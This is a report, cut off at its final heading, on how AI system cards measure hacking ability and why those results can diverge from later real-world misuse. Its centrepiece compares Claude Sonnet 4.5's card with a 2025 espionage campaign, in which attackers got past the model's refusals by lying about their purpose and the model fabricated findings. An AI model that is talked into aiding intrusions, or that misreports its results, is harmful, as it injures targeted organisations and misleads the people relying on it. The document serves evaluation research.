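# Gaps between what AI system cards report about cyber capabilities and what later use reveals

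## What a system card says about hacking ability, and how it is measured

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests the developer and its partners ran, the risks they found and the protections in the released product. One chapter usually covers how well the model can find flaws in software and exploit them, which means using them to make a system do something its owner never intended. The same skill can help defenders patch flaws and attackers break in. Some models have later done more, in attackers' hands or in stronger tests, than their cards led readers to expect, while others have matched their cards or fallen short. Judging the size of such a gap requires knowing what the cyber chapter measures.

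Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model the US developer released in September 2025, is fairly typical. It is well over a hundred pages long and covers refusals, honesty and biological weapons as well as hacking. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests, but a few outside organisations had access to the model before release and contributed results, often at short notice.

Test results help developers decide whether to release a model. Developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if it was still far enough from the thresholds, or if Anthropic had put the next tier of safeguards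 in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile the test results into an internal report, a Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and the reasoning behind the decision, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise.

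### The tests, in rising order of realism

The simplest cyber tests are knowledge benchmarks, which are sets of multiple-choice or open questions about security. They take few resources to run and make it easy to compare models. But a model that can explain a class of software flaw may still fail to exploit an example of it.

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the model has to break into a prepared target, such as a badly written web application, and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The best-known example in system cards is Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges taken from human competitions, although newer models score too high on it for the results to distinguish them. Cybench lists how long the first solver took on each challenge in the original competition. Anthropic counts a challenge as easy if that time was under 21 minutes, medium if it was up to an hour and a half, and hard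 if it was longer. Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 challenges on Sonnet 4.5 because of infrastructure problems. CTF scores can rise quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one exercise in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, lists several known weaknesses of CTFs. The challenges come with instructions on what to look for, which real targets don't provide. Solutions to public challenges also circulate online, so a model may have seen them in training. Partly for such reasons, developers also build private sets. Anthropic made 23 harder challenges with Irregular, a security company.

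CyberGym, a benchmark that Anthropic used for Sonnet 4.5, tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. The model receives a program's code and a written description of a flaw, and must produce an input that makes the program crash. A second measure counts inputs that still crash the program after that flaw has been repaired, because these point to a different flaw. Anthropic's newer models did worse than its older ones on this second measure over 30 attempts. Anthropic says this is because the newer models were better at triggering the described flaw and so found others by accident less often. The lower scores therefore probably accompanied an increase in skill. Both measures count crashes, which fall short of an attack that takes control of a machine.

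A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where the model can attempt a multi-step attack. The ranges in the Sonnet 4.5 card, which grew out of work with Carnegie Mellon University, have 25 to 50 machines each. The model has to break in, move from one machine to the next and steal critical files. Anthropic recorded whether the model got any of the files, what share it got, and how many of five attempts succeeded. An attack on a range is much closer to a real intrusion than a single puzzle is, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that ranges may have no defenders.

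The most open-ended test is the search for zero-days, flaws that nobody planted and that the software's maker doesn't know about when someone finds them. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI reported that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker rated as high severity. They also used it to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These figures are hard to dismiss because they describe real software, but they don't give a success rate, since no one knows how many flaws there were to find. The counts also depend on how long the researchers looked and how much they helped the model.

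Developers also involve people in testing. Security experts called red teamers probe a model and report what it can do. In a controlled trial, one group works on a task with the model and another works on it with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The difference in their results measures how much the model adds to human skill.

### The set-up behind a score

Each of these scores applies to a particular set-up, including the checkpoint tested, which is a saved version of the model from one point in its training. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Sonnet 4.5, including some without safety training, and found that one might do better on biology and another on hacking. Its internal assessment considered all their scores, but the card reports those of the released version unless it states otherwise. A score in the card can therefore be lower than the best one the assessors considered.

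A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold, or harness, is software that runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results, gives it tools and memory, and keeps it working in a loop. For the cyber tests, Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a code editor, several command-line sessions and a version of Linux that comes with standard hacking tools. Testers also set a token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write before they stop the attempt. A token is a word or part of one.

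These choices can change the score of the same model. CyberGym's original tests capped each output at 2,048 tokens and each attempt at 100 steps. Anthropic kept the same limit of two dollars an attempt, but let its models work with 200,000 tokens at a time, and summarise their progress and start afresh up to ten times. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did better in Anthropic's tests than in CyberGym's published results. Anthropic hypothesises that its scaffold and the looser limits explain the difference, but it did not test the two separately.

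Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. OpenAI says it aims to approximate what a determined attacker could get from a model, so it uses the highest settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. However, there is no standard method, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this makes results hard to compare across developers.

### What a model can do, will do and lets users get

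To measure what a model can do, developers test, as far as possible, a version that hardly ever refuses. Other tests measure whether the model will do what it is asked. In the online summaries of its system cards, Anthropic (2026) describes giving its models 61 cyber requests that break its rules, such as writing malware, ten times each. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, refused 84.3% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable one, refused 81.0%. Because models of such different ability refused at similar rates, a high refusal rate is no evidence that a model is weak.

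A model's ability also differs from what users can get it to do. Anthropic measured those refusals without the extra safeguards in its products, so an ordinary customer would face more obstacles than the test included. But a persistent attacker can rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Access rules matter too. OpenAI, for example, offers GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. If a critic compares a score from a heavily safeguarded version with the work of an attacker who got past the safeguards, the difference may have nothing to do with ability.

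### Thresholds for hacking ability

OpenAI's framework names two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent protection), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Such a model needs strong safeguards before release.

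A model counts as Critical if it meets either of two tests. The first is that, with tools but no human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity level and build working exploits for them in many well-protected, real-world critical systems. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end. OpenAI requires safeguards against a Critical model while it is still in development, and the 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified those safeguards.

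For more than a year, OpenAI rated no model Critical, the upper level. It rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The definitions of these levels may not last, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

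Neither definition contains a number. OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold, but its Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, and words like "many" and "reasonably hardened" leave the group considerable discretion. The Frontier Model Forum finds limited agreement across the industry on what counts as a well-protected target.

Anthropic had no such levels for hacking when it released Sonnet 4.5. The card states that the company's policy "does not define a Capability Threshold for cybersecurity" that corresponds to its safety levels. Anthropic instead watched for signs of three dangers: unskilled attackers mounting more serious attacks, a large increase in smaller attacks such as ransomware against small firms, and help for the most advanced groups, including states. However, the Forum's table of company thresholds, accurate as of January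 2026, lists an Anthropic entry for cyber operations. The two documents are consistent if that entry describes an ability Anthropic monitored without tying it to a fixed tier of safeguards. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The company's summaries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 mention thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for autonomous research, but none for hacking.

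### Why a failed test proves little

A model that captures a flag by breaking into the target has shown that it can do so, at least with that scaffold and budget. A failure is much less informative, because the checkpoint, tools, instructions or budget may have caused it, or the model may have needed another try.

The arithmetic of repeated attempts shows how much can hide behind a failure. Testers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

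pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a challenge on 5% of attempts has a 79% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts. The 30-attempt figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can easily retry. By the same formula, a model with a true success rate of 20% on a cyber range would fail all five of the attempts Anthropic allowed about a third of the time.

OpenAI treats any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Anthropic similarly wrote in the Sonnet 4.5 card that looser token limits, better scaffolds and repeated trials might together already bring out substantial ability that existing tests miss.

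A test score can overstate a model's hacking ability if the model saw the solutions in training, if the grader accepts wrong answers, or if the model found the flag by a shortcut that involved no hacking. Even a valid score shows a minimum level of ability only on the tested task. A model that succeeds on a cyber range without defenders may still fail against a company whose security team is monitoring its network.

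### Four places where a gap can arise

If a released model does something its system card gave no reason to expect, the tests may have missed an ability it already had because they used a poor scaffold or a small budget. Evaluators can check this by rerunning the test on the same model with a different set-up.

The summary may also be careless even if the tests were sound. For example, concluding that a model cannot attack networks takes much more evidence than its failure on the tested networks in five attempts, but readers in a hurry remember the conclusion. Anyone can find this kind of gap by comparing the card's conclusion with its own results, without a new experiment.

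The card may also have been accurate when it was published and later become outdated. Developers add features, outsiders write better scaffolds, and skilled users learn what the model is good for. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both allow for this to some extent. OpenAI's framework calls for new reports when a significant change in how it offers a model, such as letting customers train it further, means the old ones no longer reasonably apply. Anthropic's policy at the time of Sonnet 4.5 treated six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation as grounds for a full new assessment. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a card is outdated or the original elicitation was poor, since a scaffold written in March might have worked just as well on the developer's machines in January.

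Finally, a developer may measure an ability properly and publish the result without it affecting the decision it should have informed. The leadership can turn down safeguards that an advisory group recommends. Or there may be no rule that requires a response. With Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic could record a clear rise in hacking ability without any threshold that obliged it to act.

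## Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card compared with the 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. Its system card reported, based on feedback from red teamers, that the model could not carry out "mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Six weeks later the company announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack companies and government agencies, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Online commentators compared the two statements as soon as the news broke, and some concluded that system cards understate what models can do. Others pointed out that the attacks began before Sonnet 4.5 was released.

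### The test results for Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic designed its hardest cyber tests around three dangers and explained what a model would need to pose each one. A model would have to automate most stages of an intrusion to help unskilled groups mount serious attacks. It would have to automate both scouting and attacks to greatly increase the number of small attacks, but would only sometimes need sophisticated malicious code. It would need great skill to help the most capable attackers, but might make a difference while doing a smaller part of the attack.

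The 23 private challenges that Anthropic built with Irregular reflect these dangers. Each has a difficulty rating from 0 to 10, based on how complex the code is, how hard the flaw is to find and exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the task takes. A rating of 9 or more counts as Expert. Sonnet 4.5 did better than the earlier models, mostly on Medium and Hard challenges, but scored near zero at Expert level.

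Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* reports that the model struggled when a challenge needed expert skills or several complex steps in a row. In some runs it listed possible solutions, some of them correct, but tried none, either because it doubted they would work or because the choice distracted it. Irregular judged that the model would give only "limited help to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator".

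Anthropic considered the cyber ranges, which are networks of 25 to 50 machines each, its most realistic test. The model attacked them from a plain command line. Anthropic left out Incalmo, an attack harness that researchers had built for these ranges, because it thought the models no longer needed it. Anthropic published detailed results for four ranges, which imitated past attacks or real networks. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat earlier models on almost every measure in those four, and it stole critical files from a 30-machine network on which every earlier model had failed. No model stole anything from five other ranges.

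Anthropic interpreted those five failures as "a critical gap" in the model's ability to carry out a whole attack mostly on its own. CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5* quoted the phrase when the model came out. Overall, Anthropic concluded in the card that current models, including Sonnet 4.5, could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic attacks. It gave the red teamers' view in half a sentence and did not describe what they had tried.

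### The campaign

Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and attributes the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company detected the operation in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts and warning victims. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Some coverage confused targets with breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by claiming at least 30 breaches.

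The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets a model run commands on a computer. An operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude working in parallel. It connected them to scanners, browsers and other hacking tools, tracked each attack's progress, and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and moved between machines. In at least one technology company, it also searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. The operators overcame Claude's refusals by misleading it about who they were and what the work was for.

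People made the larger decisions. They picked the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In a shorter web version of the report, Anthropic estimated that people made four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and most of its own programming went into connecting these to Claude. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a major discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

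### How much the humans did

Anthropic estimates that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. Two timed examples in the report allow a rough check. In one, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and using an exploit, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The human share of the combined time was therefore between just under 1% (2 of 242 minutes) and about 14% (10 of 70 minutes). In the other, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes, which also gives a human share of roughly 1% to 14%.

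These shares are mostly lower than 10 to 20 percent. One likely reason is that the examples leave out work done elsewhere, such as building the framework and choosing the targets. A few minutes also seems short for checking hours of work by Claude, which often exaggerated, so either the operators checked less carefully than the report implies or the examples leave out much of the checking.

The 80 to 90 percent figure may understate the human role. Anthropic derived it from the operation's tempo, number of requests and patterns of activity, but didn't publish the calculation. If it is close to a count of actions, an agent trying hundreds of passwords would add far more to it than a person deciding which ministry to attack. The figure also doesn't show how skilled the operators had to be. Anthropic and outside experts told CyberScoop that effective AI-driven attacks still need skilled people.

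Anthropic corrected one figure in the web version the day after publication. It had originally written that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. On 14 November, it changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The first wording overstated the speed by a factor of hundreds or more.

The error matters because Anthropic used speed as evidence, writing that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". Even at the corrected rate of several requests a second, the attack was too fast for a person typing instructions. But conventional hacking tools also work faster than people, so the speed shows only that software was running the attack, not how much of the work was done by the model rather than the framework the attackers had written.

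### Which model the attackers used

Anthropic detected the campaign about two weeks before it released Sonnet 4.5, so the group used an older model unless it had early access, which nothing in the report suggests. The report and the summary by MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, both name Claude Code but no model. Anthropic (2026), a later threat report, names the model families that attackers used, but it covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most likely candidates for the 2025 campaign are Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.1, released in August 2025.

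The fairest comparison is therefore with the cards for those three models. Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the following capture-the-flag challenges, with up to 30 attempts at each:

| Type of challenge | Solved by Opus 4 | Solved by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Insecure software on a remote server | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
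| Reverse engineering | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Networks of several machines | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The rows add up to 31 and 25 challenges solved out of 58. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* gives the same solved counts but a total of 48, so the overall success rate depends on the source.

Anthropic concluded that the two models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". The campaign doesn't contradict that, since a handful of espionage intrusions, however serious for the victims, is not a catastrophe on the scale Anthropic meant. The card also contained several warnings. It reported that a Claude model had solved a network challenge without assistance for the first time, and that a model could be useful for attacking web applications even with moderate success rates. It also listed the danger that elite attackers might use a model, possibly inside a harness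 designed by experts, to run many more operations in parallel, which is close to the method of GTG-1002, the group Anthropic detected four months later.

In the card, Anthropic used the challenges with insecure remote software to rule out danger, because it thought that consistent success on them was "likely a minimum requirement for models to meaningfully assist in cyber operations". That judgement looks worse in hindsight. Sonnet 4 solved a third of these challenges and Opus 4 just over half. If the attackers used either model, it helped them a great deal without meeting the requirement. A low score on this test would then be poor evidence that a model is safe, at least against a skilled group that can choose easier ways in.

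In July, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) described Opus 4 as much better than its predecessors at multi-step attacks. Its main weakness was trouble sticking to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles. GTG-1002's framework would have partly compensated for this, since it tracked the attack's progress and decided when to start the next phase.

Less is known about Opus 4.1, the strongest model the attackers could have bought access to. Anthropic considered it a small upgrade and ran only some of its cyber tests, all automated. It did not bring in red teamers or repeat the earlier testing by government institutes. The only cyber result in the addendum is for a subset of Cybench, a public set of challenges, where Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 and Opus 4 solved 16. If the attackers used Opus 4.1, the campaign did not contradict any published range test or expert assessment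 of that model, because there were none.

### Whether the card understated the ability

The dates only partly excuse the Sonnet 4.5 card. Sonnet 4.5 did better than the older models on almost every cyber test, so if one of them could do most of the work in a real campaign, Sonnet 4.5 probably could too. It is therefore hard to reconcile Anthropic's statement that red teamers thought Sonnet 4.5 incapable of mostly autonomous operations with its later account of what an older model had been doing that same month.

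This argument covers only the models' ability. The same attackers might not have got as much out of Sonnet 4.5, because the models also differed in how often they refused requests. Anthropic tested this in Claude Code, at first without the product's extra protections. Sonnet 4.5 refused about 96% of openly malicious requests and Sonnet 4 refused 80%. When the request looked innocent but the files contained malicious code, Sonnet 4.5 refused 52% and Sonnet 4 refused 77%. With the protections switched on, both models refused at least 95% in both tests. However, GTG-1002's attempts were far more persistent than those in the tests, and they got past whatever protections were in place in September.

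The card's results fit the campaign better than the card's conclusion does. On four of the nine ranges, at least one model stole a critical asset, working from a plain command line without a human to approve its steps. Those results alone would have suggested that current models could get into some networks and would fail on many others. GTG-1002 tried to get into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded with a handful. The two rates aren't comparable, since real companies differ from ranges and Anthropic gives no exact number of intrusions. But in both cases the models succeeded against some targets and failed against others, so "unable" is a poor summary.

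The ranges were also harder than the campaign in one respect, because a model had to manage the whole attack alone, with five attempts and no specialised software. GTG-1002's operators could discard a false lead, drop a target that resisted, or settle a choice the model was stuck on. In Irregular's tests, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes listed the right answer but failed to act on it, which an experienced operator could quickly fix by choosing an option. So a model may fail most tests of complete autonomy and still do the bulk of the work for someone who steps in occasionally, which is what the report describes.

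Anthropic's caution that existing tests might miss substantial ability was accurate and proved important. But it appears 13 pages before the conclusion, which does not repeat it.

On this evidence, the card's conclusion understated what the models could do with a capable operator, although the published scores did not. Much of the problem was the term "mostly-autonomous", which Anthropic didn't define in the card or in its report on the campaign. A reader could reasonably take it to cover an operation in which people make a few decisions and the AI does the rest.

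### Ordinary attacks that were good enough

Others in the online debate argued that the card was right about advanced operations, but that attackers don't need them. Common scanning tools aren't very difficult to run, and they can find weaknesses in plenty of organisations, so a model could be dangerous even if it failed every Expert challenge.

The report supports much of this. Anthropic noted the group's "minimal reliance on proprietary tools or advanced exploit development" and concluded that offensive capability increasingly comes from coordinating ordinary tools. Nothing Anthropic described required the skills on which Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero. The model did write custom exploit code, but for a well-known type of flaw.

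This defends only part of the card's wording. Anthropic reported that the model seemed unable to conduct "mostly-autonomous *or* advanced" operations, meaning that it seemed capable of neither. An attack that uses common tools can be simple but highly autonomous. Anthropic also called the campaign "highly sophisticated" in November, which complicates the defence. The company may have meant the attack's organisation rather than its techniques, but the Expert challenges did not measure that kind of sophistication.

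A more serious problem is that difficulty was the wrong measure for at least one danger listed in Anthropic's card, a large increase in simple attacks. None of the card's published tests measured that increase directly. The 23 challenges are graded by difficulty, so they show whether a model can do something that few people can, but not how many ordinary intrusions one operator could supervise with its help. Irregular's verdict of limited help to a moderately skilled operator also concerns skill. By Anthropic's account, GTG-1002 already had skilled people and gained labour, because the AI worked on many targets at the same time and documented everything for the next team.

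### What Anthropic knew in September

The card came out about two weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign. If the investigation took the ten days the report mentions, Anthropic's threat intelligence team understood most of what had happened by about 25 September. Some commentators suggested that whoever wrote the card knew about the campaign and had decided it didn't qualify as mostly autonomous.

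Some evidence suggests that the company was drawing on this kind of experience. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), a post that accompanied the card, says that AI had become useful for cybersecurity "in practice, not just theory" and that the field had reached an inflection point. One reason it gives is that the company had stopped espionage by an actor that resembled Chinese state hackers. But the target it names is telecommunications infrastructure, which isn't among the sectors in the November report, so the post may well refer to an earlier case.

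The documents show that people at Anthropic knew about the campaign before the card appeared, and that the company was publicly discussing similar misuse at about the same time. They don't show that the people who wrote the cyber chapter had been told. Confidentiality during an active investigation would be an ordinary reason for limiting who knew.

If the card's writers knew about the campaign, their choice of words is harder to defend, because they would have described the better model as unable to do something that, by the company's own later account, its predecessor had largely done. They might have had a stricter definition of autonomy in mind, but readers had no way of knowing that. If they didn't know, the process was at fault, because the company's most relevant evidence did not reach the assessment. The chapter relies on tests and red teamers' feedback and uses no data from real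 misuse. The underlying tests were the same either way, so whether the writers knew affects how far one should trust the card's conclusions but has little bearing on what the models could do.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

All of this assumes that Anthropic described the campaign accurately. Many security researchers were unconvinced. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and reported Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file signatures that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a consultant who made the same complaint and added that the report gave no indication of how Anthropic had identified the attackers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told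 a US senator alarmed by the news that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him.

The complaint about missing evidence is strong. The report doesn't name victims or include logs or a method for calculating the AI's share of the work. Anthropic sees only what passes through its own service, so it may know little about what the operators did elsewhere. MITRE's summary repeats the main facts but adds no independent evidence of how autonomous the attack was. It attributes the attack slightly more cautiously, to an actor with a "likely China nexus".

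LeCun's point about motives is weaker. Anthropic does benefit if people believe that its models are powerful and that AI needs regulation. But it also disclosed in the report that attackers had fooled its model for long enough to break into several organisations, and that the model made things up while working for them. A company that only wanted to advertise could have left out the fabrications.

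TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why the models would give these attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users have a much harder time with them. He seems to have misunderstood Anthropic's figure, which is the share of the work that the AI did, whether or not that work succeeded. The attackers got into only a few of their targets and received a good deal of false information. Their results may not have been very different from those of the frustrated professionals Tentler had in mind, except that the attackers could keep trying against 30 organisations.

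His scepticism still matters for judging the system card, because doubts about the report narrow the gap between the two documents. If people did much more than 10 to 20 percent of the work, or if the attackers' framework made most of the decisions, the red teamers' assessment could be roughly correct. Anyone who argues from this case that system cards seriously understate ability has to accept figures that only Anthropic can verify. It takes much less trust in Anthropic to accept that current models could help a skilled group break into some real networks. The range results had already suggested this. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray advised organisations to prepare for AI-enabled attacks whatever the truth about this one.

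## Red-team feedback as evidence

Anthropic relied on feedback from red teamers when it wrote that Sonnet 4.5 could not run mostly autonomous operations. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists expert red teaming as one of the three main ways to assess misuse, along with automated tests and human uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Readers can usually look up how an automated test works, but they often see only the conclusion of expert feedback, even though its value depends on how the experts worked.

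### How experts' views reach a card

The developer chooses the testers, who may be its own security staff, a specialist company or a government institute. It gives them access to a model checkpoint, through anything from a chat window to a full agent scaffold, and tells them what to look for. The testers report back after days or weeks, and the staff who write the system card condense their reports.

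Each of these choices can change the conclusion. For instance, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack twice as often as an earlier one.

Safeguards can matter even more. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced security requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that refuses less, completed 95.0%. An expert who tried such requests on the ordinary version would have learned almost nothing about the model's skill.

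Some red teamers instead attack the safeguards, and Anthropic reports such work in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If those testers get no help with hacking, that is evidence only about the safeguards. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than its predecessor at most cyber tests without safeguards and about equal with them, so a reader who saw only the results with safeguards would have missed the improvement.

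Developers disclose very different amounts about their experts' work. The table compares Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It covers only the experts' work on hacking.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nova Premier | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | "Red teamers" | Amazon's security teams | OpenAI's own experts |
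| Number of testers | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Time | Not given | Not given | Model ran for up to 12 hours on one target, 41 on the other |
| Tools | Not given | Not given | OpenAI's Codex harness, web access, up to 64 sub-agents |
| Safeguards | Not given | On | Not given |
| Task | Not given | Write malware; find flaws in open-source code | Break into a browser and an operating system |

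Anthropic has since published more detail in at least one case. According to the blog post *It was in the system card*, the card for Claude Opus 5 reproduces AISI's findings word for word, so readers can see that AISI had an early checkpoint and allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on its ranges. Quoting the testers directly also avoids the risk that a developer's staff will summarize a careful judgement carelessly.

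### Amazon's evaluation of Nova Premier

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's threshold for hacking. A model crosses it by giving "material uplift", beyond what public research and tools offer, that would enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. The obvious way to test this is to give some moderately skilled people the model and others only the public tools.

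For hacking, Amazon's security teams instead worked with Nova Premier on two tasks. In the first, they guided the model through writing malware in several stages, aiming for code that no security product would detect. In the second, they had it search for flaws in open-source programs. Amazon calls this zero-day discovery, but the teams used versions from before a fix, so the programs' developers already knew of at least some of the flaws. Krishna and colleagues report no comparison group.

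The teams found that the model deflected malicious requests, or that content filters intervened when the conversation turned to advanced evasion. They concluded that Nova Premier met the company's safety requirements. Their findings are reasonable evidence about the product with its safeguards on, but they provide little evidence about the model's ability, because the filters stopped the teams from seeing what the model would have done next.

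Amazon's automated tests suggest that the difference was real. In one capture-the-flag challenge, Nova Premier worked out how to build a malicious file, but a filter blocked it before it wrote the exploit. Amazon attributes several other failures partly to safety training. If that is right, the flat score on these challenges, which Amazon considers reassuring, partly reflects safety training rather than lack of ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised the same concern about Amazon's separate tests of AI research ability and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards disabled. Amazon names no outside reviewer for the hacking tests.

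### Trials with and without AI

Some studies of "uplift" have no human participants. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, mainly uses capture-the-flag challenges to assess uplift in hacking. Other studies are very small. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines how close one novice with an AI agent could come to the results of entrants in a national hacking challenge. A study with one participant can show that a result is possible, but not how much the AI contributed to it.

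RAND, a US research institute, ran a much larger trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes 157 participants, some novices and others with a technical background. A randomly chosen half got AI tools, with models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants tried to complete three attack chains, each a series of steps from first access to the final goal.

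AI access made little measurable difference. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues think the AI gave novices basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally at every step.

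A "not significant" result is weak reassurance in a trial of this size. Even if all 157 people had attempted the same chain and about half had succeeded, chance alone could easily have produced a difference of up to 16 percentage points between the groups. A comparison of novices alone is even less precise, so the trial is compatible with both no effect on novices and quite a large one.

Half of the participants with AI also met refusals from its safeguards, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. Such refusals are realistic for a casual misuser, but they mean that the trial measured the product as sold, with its safeguards in place.

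Opus 4.1 is also one of the models that the GTG-1002 spies may have used that same September. The two results don't conflict, because the spies were skilled and had built a framework that let Claude act on its own, whereas RAND's participants were less skilled and used the models as chatbots. RAND's trial therefore doesn't show what professionals can do with the same models.

The findings also went out of date quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung. Since both the model and the software around it had changed, the comparison doesn't show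 which mattered more. One model also used progress that another had left on a target, so at least one run was easier than it looked.

A competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggests the opposite about who benefits from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports results for 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't, over three days and 36 challenges. Experienced teams gained a good deal from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. If teams chose whether to use AI, the groups may have differed in other ways too, and RAND's random assignment is the better design. But the competition included strong teams, which RAND's trial largely left out and which matter more for judging a statement about advanced operations.

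### XBOW's test of Mythos Preview

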